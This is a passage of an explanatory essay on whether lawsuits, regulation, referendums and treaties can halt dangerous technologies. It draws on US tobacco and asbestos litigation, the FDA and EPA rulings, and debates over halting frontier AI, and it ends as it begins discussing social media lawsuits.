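# Can Courts and Collective Choice Halt or Reverse a Dangerous Technology?

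## What it means to halt a technology, and who can order it

Halting a technology means ending its development, manufacture or sale, temporarily or permanently. A reversal goes further and withdraws a technology already in use. Legislatures, regulators, voters and judges have all attempted one or the other. In the 2020s campaigners began to demand a halt to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and in 2025 and 2026 plaintiffs asked judges to freeze AI development. Campaigners cite tobacco, asbestos, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear power as technologies that societies halted or reversed. Sceptics reply that those cases were different or that the halts did not last. Some doubt that people can refuse a useful technology at all.

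### The claim that technologies spread regardless

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, raised that doubt by asking whether we have ever said no. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar looked for societies that had consciously rejected a new technology and found a "pronounced pattern of proliferation". The book mainly concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the printing press, which spread through a whole economy and set off further inventions. Suleyman argues that these technologies spread by default. They get cheaper, other people copy and adapt them, and their makers lose control of what happens next. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), he recounts that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers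 wanted music. Rulers did sometimes resist new technology. The Ottomans were slow to accept the printing press and Japan's shoguns shut out most foreign trade, but both countries eventually adopted the foreign technology. Suleyman expects AI to be even harder to hold back because states compete over it, investors stand to make fortunes and researchers publish openly.

Suleyman and Bhaskar use "containment" to mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. They write that containment looks impossible but "must be possible", and they propose ten steps towards it.

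In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a more exact version of the claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasoned that cutting funding for one line of research delays it, but progress elsewhere brings better instruments and understanding, until the neglected line takes only a tiny effort to complete. Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or if people could develop some technology but never did, even as research in general continued. Advocates of a permanent halt to AI are betting on the second possibility.

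Neither Suleyman's history nor Bostrom's conjecture gives a date. Japan's closure lasted more than two centuries. That is a delay on the scale of world history, but people who want time to make a dangerous technology safe would welcome a small fraction of it. Bostrom also notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so a country could know how to build something and still not build it without contradicting the conjecture.

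### The argument that societies can refuse

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Societies have halted technologies that had strong incentives behind them.
2. Choice halted those technologies, and not only cost or technical failure.
3. The means that worked then can reach frontier AI.

If all three hold, societies can halt frontier AI. Whether they should is another matter, and so is whether they will.

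Evidence for the premise about incentives is easy to find but hard to assess. Surveys of past restraint, such as Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, list dozens of delayed or abandoned technologies. Maas reasonably thinks that even a long list is probably too short, because people remember dangerous new weapons while the ones nobody built end up in footnotes. But a shelved project supports the argument only if somebody had strong reason to want it when it stopped. A manufacturer that drops a product after a cheap substitute arrives gives up little, so its decision is weak evidence.

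It is harder to prove that a technology was abandoned by choice. Maas warns against assuming, after the fact, that an abandoned technology could never have worked, but he finds that in some cases the people in charge apparently did think it unworkable or too expensive. In others, political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling decided the matter. He finds genuine concern over risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases." Those cases show that a technology can be abandoned for such reasons, but they are fairly weak evidence that it will happen again.

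Cost and choice also overlap. If an owner closes a plant because jury verdicts have made it unprofitable, the reason is cost, but courts imposed that cost, so it would be odd to call the closure a technical failure. To judge the effect of courts and collective choice, historians must compare what happened with what would have happened had nobody sued, legislated or voted, which they can only estimate.

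Whether AI can be halted depends on who builds it, where, and which legal tools apply to them. Maas finds encouragement in the historical record, but he concedes in the Verfassungsblog essay that AI seems to lack several features that made restraint easier for other technologies.

### Five things that "stopped" can mean

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the different ways of halting a technology. A factory beside a river makes a wood preservative that is effective and sells well. The preservative also seeps into the neighbours' wells, and some of the carpenters who brush it on fall ill. Two rival companies make the same preservative, one in the same country and one abroad. A university laboratory is working on a stronger version. Anyone can read the recipe in an old patent.

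If the company gives up the preservative, its rivals pick up its customers, and as much preservative as before may reach the market. A promise by a single AI developer has the same limit. In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that could "run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). He called this a novel position in the industry, which implies that he did not expect competitors to be making the same promise.

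Or the company may withdraw one product, the tin that carpenters buy, and keep selling an industrial grade or a new formula. That is a reversal for the withdrawn product, but the technology is still in use.

Use of a technology may fall without anyone withdrawing it. For example, builders might read about illnesses linked to a building material and switch to steel, cutting the material's sales by half. The factory that makes it would still run for the remaining customers, and the others may come back if steel becomes expensive.

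A halt can apply to research alone. For example, a university laboratory might stop developing a stronger wood preservative while the existing one stays on sale. This would not help a carpenter whom the existing product has made sick, but it is what someone who fears the next preservative more than the current one wants. Many campaigners against frontier AI are in that position. The systems they fear most do not exist yet, so a fall in the use of today's chatbots would not satisfy them.

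Finally, people may lose the knowledge of how to make the preservative, but no court or legislature can order that. As long as a library holds the patent, any competent chemist can start making it again. The problem is harder with an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the working product survives the developer's closure along with the recipe.

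Much of the dispute over inevitability arises because people use one word for different outcomes. Production need not resume just because people still know how to make a product, and research may continue after sales end. Bostrom's conjecture, if true, rules out a permanent loss of the capability, but it is compatible with a ban on sale that lasts for centuries.

### What a judge can order

If the neighbours and the carpenters go to court, the most familiar remedy they can seek is damages, which is money for harm. A carpenter who has fallen ill can sue under product liability, the rules that make a maker pay for harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning. If he wins, the company pays him and may carry on as before. Damages end production only indirectly, when there are so many claims that the owners, their lenders or their insurers decide the business is not worth keeping. The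 rival abroad pays nothing if it has no sales or property in the country. Courts normally award damages only after an injury, so damages are a poor remedy for any harm so large that the company could never pay for it.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys faces penalties for contempt. A judge can use an injunction to stop an activity directly, such as discharge into a river or the sale of a product. The order binds the company, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps them evade it, but not competitors who were not sued. The judge can loosen or lift the order when circumstances change.

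If the preservative reaches the town's drinking water, the town or the state can sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The judge may then order abatement, which requires the company to remove the nuisance or pay to repair its effects. Abatement can cover preservative that the company sold decades ago and that still seeps out of fence posts, although courts disagree on whether a maker is liable in nuisance for a product it has already sold. Even after cleaning up the water, the company can keep selling the preservative.

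Many lawsuits settle before trial. In a settlement with conduct terms, the company pays and promises to change its behavior, for example by putting a warning on its product or ending advertisements to householders. Such promises can go further than anything the judge could have ordered, because the company agrees to them, but they bind only the companies that sign. If the judge writes the terms into a court order, a breach can be contempt. Otherwise, the other side has to sue again to enforce the agreement.

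### The test for an early injunction

A lawsuit can take years, and the preservative goes on seeping meanwhile. A plaintiff can therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the court is still deciding the case. In federal court she must establish four things, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008):

- she is likely to win the case;
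- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides tips in her favour;
- the order is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable when money paid later cannot compensate for it. Illness from a poisoned well would usually qualify, but a few months' lost rent would not. The judge weighs this harm against the factory's losses and, in assessing the public interest, may consider everyone else who depends on the river or the preservative.

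*Winter* itself concerned a technology, a type of active sonar that the Navy regarded as the only proven way to find quiet diesel-electric submarines. The Navy was training crews to use it off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. Environmental groups sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. The district judge first banned the sonar from the exercises. An appeals court found the ban too broad, and the judge replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy contested two of them, which required it to shut the sonar down when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce its power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court struck out both, so the Navy could use the sonar subject to the other four restrictions.

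The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case only had to show a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The majority found this too lenient and required that harm be likely, but it decided the case on other grounds. The appeals court had calculated from the Navy's own figures that the exercises would cause 564 physical injuries to marine mammals and 170,000 disturbances of their behaviour. The majority held that even if the plaintiffs had shown irreparable injury, the need for trained crews outweighed it, and it did not consider the question close. A plaintiff can therefore prove irreparable harm and still lose because the public interest outweighs it.

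Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote for the majority, thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". Plaintiffs who oppose a novel technology could cite that remark, but it would give them only weak support because he was discussing a statute whose purpose is to make agencies gather information before they act. He also wanted the remedy to match the violation. The groups' legal claim was that the Navy must write an impact statement, and with national security at stake he saw no basis for stopping the training until it had written one. The owner of a factory whose only offence is a missing permit could similarly argue that the judge should order the owner to get the permit and let the factory stay open.

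Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, preferred a sliding scale, under which a plaintiff who is very likely to win can get an injunction by showing a lower likelihood of harm. A related idea is to weigh the probability of a harm against its size, which matters most in suits over possible catastrophes.

### Who may sue

A plaintiff must also have standing, the right to bring the case. In federal court she must show that she has suffered or likely will suffer an injury, that the defendant likely caused or will cause it, and that the order she wants would likely redress it. The neighbour with the poisoned well can show this with little trouble. A campaigner three states away lacks standing if her only complaint is that she believes nobody should make the preservative.

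A plaintiff may also challenge a product's approval instead of suing its maker. An order against the factory does not bind its rivals, but if an agency must approve the preservative before anyone can sell it, a ruling against the approval can stop every seller at once. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion tried this with the abortion drug mifepristone, and a district judge in effect ordered the drug off the market. The Supreme Court suspended that order during the appeals. An appeals court then narrowed the dispute to rules that the Food and Drug Administration had relaxed in 2016 and 2021. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the plaintiffs had no standing.

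The plaintiffs neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the Court held that wanting it to be less available to other people was not an injury. The doctors argued that they would have to treat patients with complications, but the justices found that chain of causes too speculative. The associations pointed to the money they had spent on studies and advocacy, but the Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". The Court answered the objection that perhaps nobody could then challenge the rules by saying that some issues belong to the political process, where objectors can take their concerns to agencies and legislatures. People with a concrete injury can still sue, but the ruling closes the federal courts to those whose only complaint is that a product is bad for society. If the law does not require a product to be approved in advance, opponents also have no approval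 to challenge.

The constitutional limits on federal standing do not bind state courts, and some states let more plaintiffs sue. California's unfair competition law, a statute against unlawful or unfair business practices, lets the attorney general and certain local prosecutors seek an injunction without any injury of their own, while a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. So the state could sue the factory where the distant campaigner could not. States also have their own tests for early orders. California judges chiefly consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. Florida calls such an order a temporary injunction and uses a four-part test close to the federal one. A plaintiff may lose the benefit of a friendlier state rule, because an out-of-state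 company can often move the case to federal court.

### Bans, votes and treaties

Collective choice is a decision made for a whole society or group of states by statute, regulation, referendum or treaty, and it doesn't require anyone to prove a personal injury first.

If the legislature has given an agency power over chemicals, the agency can ban the preservative nationwide, which binds the domestic rival, importers and any future companies. Depending on the statute, the agency may be able to act before anyone falls ill and to ban research as well as sale. It can also impose a moratorium, a halt that lasts for a set time or until a condition is met, such as the completion of a safety study. Makers can challenge a ban in court, typically by arguing that the agency exceeded its powers or ignored evidence, and a later government can repeal it. The ban does not close the factory abroad, which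 may well expand.

In a referendum, the voters decide. The United States has no national referendum, though many states let citizens put laws on the ballot. A state vote could close a factory but leave the company free to reopen it across the state line, and federal law can override the result. Other countries hold national referendums, though some are only advisory, and a later majority may reverse even a binding one.

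Restraining the rival abroad takes trade pressure or a treaty. In a treaty, governments promise one another to end production, and each must then enforce the promise against its own factories. The treaty doesn't bind a government that never joins, and many treaties let a member leave after giving notice. The drafters can make staying out expensive, for example by forbidding members to buy the preservative from non-members. They also have to decide how to check compliance. Inspectors can easily find a factory on a river, but they would have more trouble finding a chemist with the old patent and a few barrels.

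## Tobacco and asbestos lawsuits

Americans began suing cigarette makers in 1954 and asbestos makers in the 1960s. Both products killed huge numbers of people, both industries hid what they knew, and juries eventually punished both. American factories now use almost no asbestos, but anyone aged 21 or over can still buy cigarettes, and no judge ordered either outcome.

### Why smokers lost for forty years

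The first plaintiffs, smokers with lung cancer or their families, argued that cigarettes were unreasonably dangerous and that the makers had failed to warn them. According to Justia's *Tobacco Lawsuits Alleging Product Defects*, the industry won almost every case. Its lawyers disputed that smoking had caused the cancer and also invoked assumption of risk, the rule that someone who knowingly accepts a danger cannot make another person pay for the result. The companies were therefore denying any proven link with cancer while telling juries that smokers knew the danger, but either defence could defeat a claim on its own.

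In the 1980s smokers sued again, now arguing that the companies had known about both cancer and addiction. Nearly 150 suits were pending when the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* appeared. In it, Richard Daynard, a law professor who supported the plaintiffs' lawyers, put the chance of some favourable verdicts at virtually 100 percent. The industry's lawyers were just as confident in their defence, because smokers had received more warnings each year.

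Congress had supplied many of those warnings. Since 1966 it had required one on every pack, and this law became one of the industry's best defences. The companies argued that it pre-empted, or displaced, state-law claims that they should have said more. In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court threw the award out. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings after 1969, but let fraud claims proceed. The family's lawyers had already spent far more than the award, and they dropped the case.

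The tobacco companies also set out to make suing them ruinously expensive. *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes a strategy of needlessly running up plaintiffs' costs, so that only a tiny share of sick smokers ever sued. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in an internal memo that the company won by making the other side spend all its money, rather than by spending all of its own.

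### The documents and the states

In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied them. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that its business was selling nicotine, an addictive drug. Weeks before the parcel arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

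The papers helped plaintiffs argue fraud, but tobacco companies could still argue that a smoker who sued had chosen to smoke. They could not use that argument against a state, which could also afford a long case. *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, an article on encyclopedia.com, recounts how Michael Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, discussed the litigation with the lawyer Richard Scruggs and a friend named Lewis. They knew that states were spending huge sums through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating smokers, and more than 40 states brought similar suits.

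In June 1997 the tobacco companies and the states agreed on a national deal that needed an act of Congress. According to HHS, Senator John McCain's bill to carry it out would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over tobacco and set aside $2.5 billion a year for prevention. The companies would also have paid up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The bill failed in 1998, and the attorneys general then negotiated a settlement with the companies limited to terms that did not need Congress.

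### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, five territories and Washington, DC. A Massachusetts state page, *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, puts the base payments at more than $204 billion through 2025, while the US Tobacco Atlas page *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* gives $246 billion over 25 years. The larger figure matches the total when the other four states' separate settlements are included. The payments have no end date, and the states may spend the money as they like.

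The companies also agreed to stop marketing through billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, according to the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*, and millions of their internal documents became public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement* lists a ban on targeting young people and a limit of one brand-name sponsorship a year. A legislature that imposed these terms would have faced a challenge under the First Amendment, which gives advertising some protection, but the companies gave up that objection by signing.

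*Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, by Viscusi and Hersch, found that spending on marketing rose after the settlement, mostly in the form of price discounts. It also found that the settlement worked largely like an excise tax, because companies paid according to how much they sold. According to *On 20th Anniversary of State Tobacco Settlement (the MSA)*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the major companies raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack from 1998 to 2000, and about half of the increase went to profit. Smokers therefore more than covered the companies' payments. About 40 other tobacco companies later joined the agreement, which made it harder for anyone to undercut the new price.

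The settlement gave the states a financial stake in the industry's survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a $10.1 billion verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than thirty state attorneys general, whose offices had been suing the company five years earlier, asked for a smaller bond so that the settlement payments would continue.

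The agreement became a model for later litigation, including cases over social media in which Meta has settled, but it did not cover smokers' own claims. Grady Carter, a lifetime smoker, won the first verdict that a tobacco company paid, according to HHS. In Florida a class action, a single suit on behalf of many people with similar injuries, led to a punitive award of $145 billion. The state's supreme court overturned the award in 2006 and broke up the class, but it let former members sue separately without having to prove again that cigarettes were addictive, that they caused disease or that the makers had been negligent. The ruling weakened the companies' old defences, and about 8,000 former members sued. By the end of 2013 plaintiffs had won 71 of the 105 trials that HHS counted, but the companies kept selling cigarettes.

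### The racketeering case

The federal government sued the major manufacturers in 1999, mainly under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law aimed at organised crime. It used RICO to accuse them of a decades-long fraud about the dangers of smoking. It asked for $280 billion, which it traced to sales between 1971 and 2001 to people who had become addicted before they turned 21.

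The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that demand partway through the trial. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held that the act lets judges "prevent and restrain" future violations, and that taking past profits, a remedy called disgorgement, does neither. The government had argued for a broad reading of a judge's power to do justice. The majority answered that the remedies Congress had chosen to list were all aimed at future conduct. Those remedies can still be severe, since a judge may bar someone from a line of business or even dissolve a company if necessary to prevent more racketeering.

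Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* records that Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had violated the act and would probably do so again. She ordered them to stop making false health claims, drop descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", and publish corrections. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability and most of her order but released the trade organisations. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to revive disgorgement and allow programmes to help smokers quit. The Court declined to hear the case in 2010. After more disputes over wording, the corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017.

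Kessler's order fits the principle in *Winter* that a remedy should match the violation. The companies had broken the law by lying about cigarettes, so she could order them to stop lying. Selling cigarettes was legal and remained so after the fraud was proved.

### Why no regulator can ban cigarettes

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices that deliver the drug nicotine. It proposed restricting sales and advertising to minors, not banning the product, but tobacco companies sued. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency.

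Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, relied on the FDA's own finding that cigarettes were unsafe. The FDA may allow a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, so she reasoned that if the law covered cigarettes, the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all on the assumption that sales would continue. She concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA any power over cigarettes. The dissenters thought the agency could choose a milder remedy, since a sudden ban might drive millions of addicted people to a black market.

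Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, in a law that used some of the language from McCain's failed bill. The FDA can now restrict marketing, review new products and order changes to existing ones, including lower nicotine levels. It may not ban all cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, because Congress reserved that decision for itself.

### How much of the fall in smoking lawsuits explain

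The share of American adults who smoked cigarettes fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 24 percent in 1998 and about 10 percent in 2024. More than half of the decline came before the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, in years when smokers lost nearly every case. During those years the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes cancer, broadcasters stopped carrying cigarette advertisements, taxes rose and many workplaces banned smoking. Lawsuits may have added to the bad publicity, but they can hardly have been the main cause of this earlier decline.

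Litigation more plausibly caused some of the fall in smoking since 1998. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4 percent, and that roughly half of the cut comes from people quitting or never starting. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so the settlement's increase of $1.10 was about 50 percent. By that rule of thumb, it would have reduced the share of adults who smoke by about two percentage points, out of a total fall of fourteen. This rough estimate leaves out any effects of the settlement other than higher prices.

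The settlement also paid for an advertising campaign called "truth", which told teenagers how tobacco companies had manipulated people like them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (*American Journal of Public Health*, 2005) compared places where young people had seen more of the advertisements with places where they had seen fewer. They attributed about 22 percent of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign, though places with more advertising may also have differed in other ways that affected smoking.

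Taxes probably reduced smoking more than the lawsuits did. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids put the average combined state and federal tax at 63 cents a pack in 1998 and $2.79 twenty years later, an increase about twice as large as the price rise that followed the settlement. The effects are hard to separate, however, because the settlement itself acted as a tax, and the documents that lawyers obtained made it easier for legislators to vote for higher taxes and smoking bans. Litigation probably caused a modest part of the fall in smoking directly and an unknown further part through its effect on legislation.

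### Banning sales by year of birth

Some governments have begun to phase out cigarette sales by law, according to buyers' year of birth. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco at any age to people born on or after 1 January 2009. An adult who buys it for them also commits an offence, according to the NHS page *What is the new law on tobacco*. The oldest people affected turn 18 on the day the ban begins, so no one who can already legally buy cigarettes will lose that right.

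Rishi Sunak's Conservative government proposed the policy in 2023, and the Labour government that followed carried it through, according to Rigley's *Last generation of smokers*. Official modelling projects that the number of smokers will fall from 5.5 million in 2023 to about 700,000 in 2056, though enforcement, smuggling and later parliaments could all change that. The law also doesn't apply to current smokers, who make up 10.3 percent of adults in England, according to *New year, new smokefree future* by the campaign charity ASH.

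New Zealand's parliament passed an earlier ban, with the same birth-date cutoff, in 2022. The law also required deep cuts to nicotine levels and to the number of shops that could sell tobacco. A new coalition government repealed the whole law in February 2024, before its main measures had taken effect. The incoming finance minister had said that revenue from continued tobacco sales would help pay for tax cuts.

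Since 1 November 2025, the Maldives has banned both the sale of tobacco to people born on or after 1 January 2007 and their use of it. The ban also applies to tourists. In the United States, Massachusetts's highest court in 2024 upheld the town of Brookline's ban on tobacco sales to anyone born in this century. Because customers can buy tobacco in the next town, Brookline's law is more useful for judging whether such a ban is lawful than whether it works.

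### Asbestos in court

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre. Car makers used it in brakes, and builders used it in cement, flooring and insulation. US consumption rose from about 20,400 tons in 1900 to a peak of 803,000 tons in 1973, according to the US Geological Survey. People who breathe the dust can develop asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, or cancer, often decades later.

Clarence Borel insulated pipes and boilers in Texas for 33 years and contracted asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Workers' compensation generally prevents employees from suing their own employer, so he sued the companies that had made the insulation, but he died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, upheld a verdict worth about $79,000. The court required manufacturers to know what an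 expert would know about their product, to test it and to warn the people who worked with it. The companies argued assumption of risk here too. The defence failed because Borel had known that the dust was unpleasant and probably bad for him, but not that it could kill him.

Other workers could now use the same reasoning. In August 1982 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy although it was still solvent on paper. It faced about 16,500 suits and expected tens of thousands more. When the reorganised company emerged from bankruptcy in 1988, the court sent all present and future claims to a trust funded by the company. The trust soon ran short of money and paid most victims only a fraction of what it judged their claims to be worth. Johns-Manville gave up asbestos and still makes insulation, mostly from fibreglass.

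The RAND Corporation study *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., 2005) counted about 730,000 claimants through 2002 and $70 billion in spending on claims. At least 73 companies had gone bankrupt. As each manufacturer failed, lawyers looked for others to sue, including firms that had only used asbestos in their products or buildings.

### The federal ban that failed

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law that lets it restrict chemicals posing an "unreasonable risk". In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

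Manufacturers challenged the EPA's asbestos ban, and the Fifth Circuit struck most of it down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the Toxic Substances Control Act required the "least burdensome" rule that would reduce the risk enough. The EPA had compared the ban only with no new regulation, and had not estimated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost. Under the court's reading, the agency had to start with the mildest option and show that each alternative would not reduce the risk enough before it could impose a ban.

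The judges also objected to the costs of particular bans, using the EPA's own figures for the next thirteen years:

| Product | Lives saved | Total cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

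These costs look excessive partly because the EPA counted only the lives saved up to 2000. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, but the agency treated any lives saved after 2000 as an unquantified benefit. The court would not let unquantified benefits justify unlimited costs.

The EPA's case was also weak because the agency declined to weigh the risks of asbestos substitutes. Some likely replacements also caused cancer, and a study that the EPA had commissioned warned that brakes without asbestos might be less safe in older cars. The judges said that deaths from substitutes counted the same as deaths from asbestos, and thought the agency might cause more deaths than it prevented.

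*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) draws on the EPA's archives to dispute the conclusion of many environmentalists and officials that a law too weak to ban asbestos could not ban anything. Rothschild found that the EPA had the information to justify its ban but refused to put numbers and money values on many of the benefits. The EPA had also fought for years with the White House budget office, which wanted the workplace safety agency to deal with asbestos instead. Rothschild's account makes the defeat look more avoidable. Still, the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the law before Congress changed it in 2016.

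In a follow-up ruling, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the Fifth Circuit preserved one part of the ban, which covered products that nobody was making, importing or processing in the United States on the day the EPA issued the rule. The agency could therefore stop abandoned uses from returning but could not end existing ones.

Asbestos use had already fallen roughly 90% from its peak when the EPA issued the ban, and it kept falling after the court struck the ban down. Consumption fell from 820 tons in 2010, according to USGS figures, to about 50 tons in 2025. Flanagan (2026), in *Asbestos*, attributes the decline to health and liability concerns, which led manufacturers to switch to other materials and new technology.

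### The 2024 ban

By 2015 the chlor-alkali industry was the only one in the country still using raw asbestos. Its plants make chlorine and caustic soda by passing electricity through salt water, and some use asbestos diaphragms to keep the products apart. Those plants had not switched away from asbestos despite four decades of lawsuits.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, as Bergeson & Campbell explain in *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025). Rothschild shows that the chemical industry had reason to want a new federal law, because states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards and manufacturers often changed a product nationwide to satisfy the strictest state. Republicans agreed to strengthen the EPA in exchange for limits on what states could do.

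The EPA used its new power in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use. According to the EPA's *Risk Management for Asbestos, Part 1*, imports for chlorine production had to stop at once. Of the eight plants that still used asbestos diaphragms, six must convert within five years, and the other two may take up to twelve if their owner is switching several plants to a different technology. Most asbestos gaskets are banned after two years, but the government's Savannah River nuclear site may use them through 2037.

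Industry groups sued over the asbestos ban because they found it too strict, while unions and health campaigners sued because they found it too weak. In June 2025 the Trump administration's EPA told the court that it would spend about 30 months reconsidering the ban. It dropped that plan within weeks, after a public outcry (Phillis and St. John, 2025, *Trump administration pulls back plan to rewrite asbestos ban*).

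On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges to the EPA's asbestos rule because none of the challengers had proved standing, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026). The trade associations had thought it obvious that the rule injured their members, but the judges wanted evidence and refused to accept any after oral argument. The unions and campaigners had shown only a general risk of more exposure.

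The ban therefore stands, though no court has ruled that it is lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) compares that decision to *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. A future administration could also rewrite the asbestos rule, although plants that have paid to convert would have little reason to go back.

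### Why liability nearly ended asbestos but not cigarettes

Manufacturers could replace asbestos with materials that did the same job. Glass fibre insulates pipes, and drivers don't notice what their brake pads are made of. Chlorine plants support this explanation, because switching was expensive there and asbestos survived the lawsuits. Only a regulator moved to end its use in those plants. Replacing their diaphragms required new equipment and extensive construction, and the chlorine maker Olin insisted that acceptable alternatives did not exist, as Chemical Processing reported in *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025).

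Smokers wanted nicotine, many were addicted to it, and for most of the litigation's history no other product delivered it nearly as well. Most kept buying cigarettes when the price rose by half, so the companies could fund the largest civil settlement in American history and still increase their profits. An asbestos company that raised prices to cover its legal costs would have lost its customers to fibreglass.

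Smokers risked their health, but companies that bought asbestos also risked lawsuits. These buyers included shipyards, builders and car makers, which had lawyers, insurers and workers who might fall ill. Once courts began to hold users of asbestos liable as well as makers, each purchase increased the buyer's legal risk. Juries also found it easier to blame smokers, who knew they were smoking, than insulation workers whose suppliers had never warned them.

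Finally, the states, which were the largest plaintiffs in the tobacco cases, wanted the defendants to stay in business because they were to receive payments for as long as people bought cigarettes. Asbestos victims also needed the companies to stay solvent, but they were suing over past exposure, so a company could owe them billions even if it never sold another ton of asbestos. Further sales would have earned the company little and exposed it to new claims.

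Neither set of American lawsuits had much effect outside the United States. Flanagan estimates that the world consumed 930,000 tons of asbestos in 2025, more than the United States used in its peak year. World consumption has fallen by more than half since 2000, but builders in Asia still buy asbestos for roofing sheets and cement pipes, and Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine it.

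## Lawsuits over social media and chatbots

In the early 2020s American lawyers began to sue software companies the way they had sued tobacco companies. Parents, school districts and state attorneys general have since filed thousands of suits claiming that social media companies hook children on their apps and damage their mental health. The main defendants are Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the owners of YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. In 2026 the first cases reached juries, and Meta agreed to pay most of the states up to $17.1 billion. Families also sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. It went bankrupt the same year, but its chatbots and the social media apps are all still running.

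### Suing over design instead of content

Social media companies have two defences that can end a case before it reaches a jury. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment also protects many decisions about which speech to publish and how to arrange it. A family that sues Instagram for showing their daughter harmful posts is therefore likely to lose.

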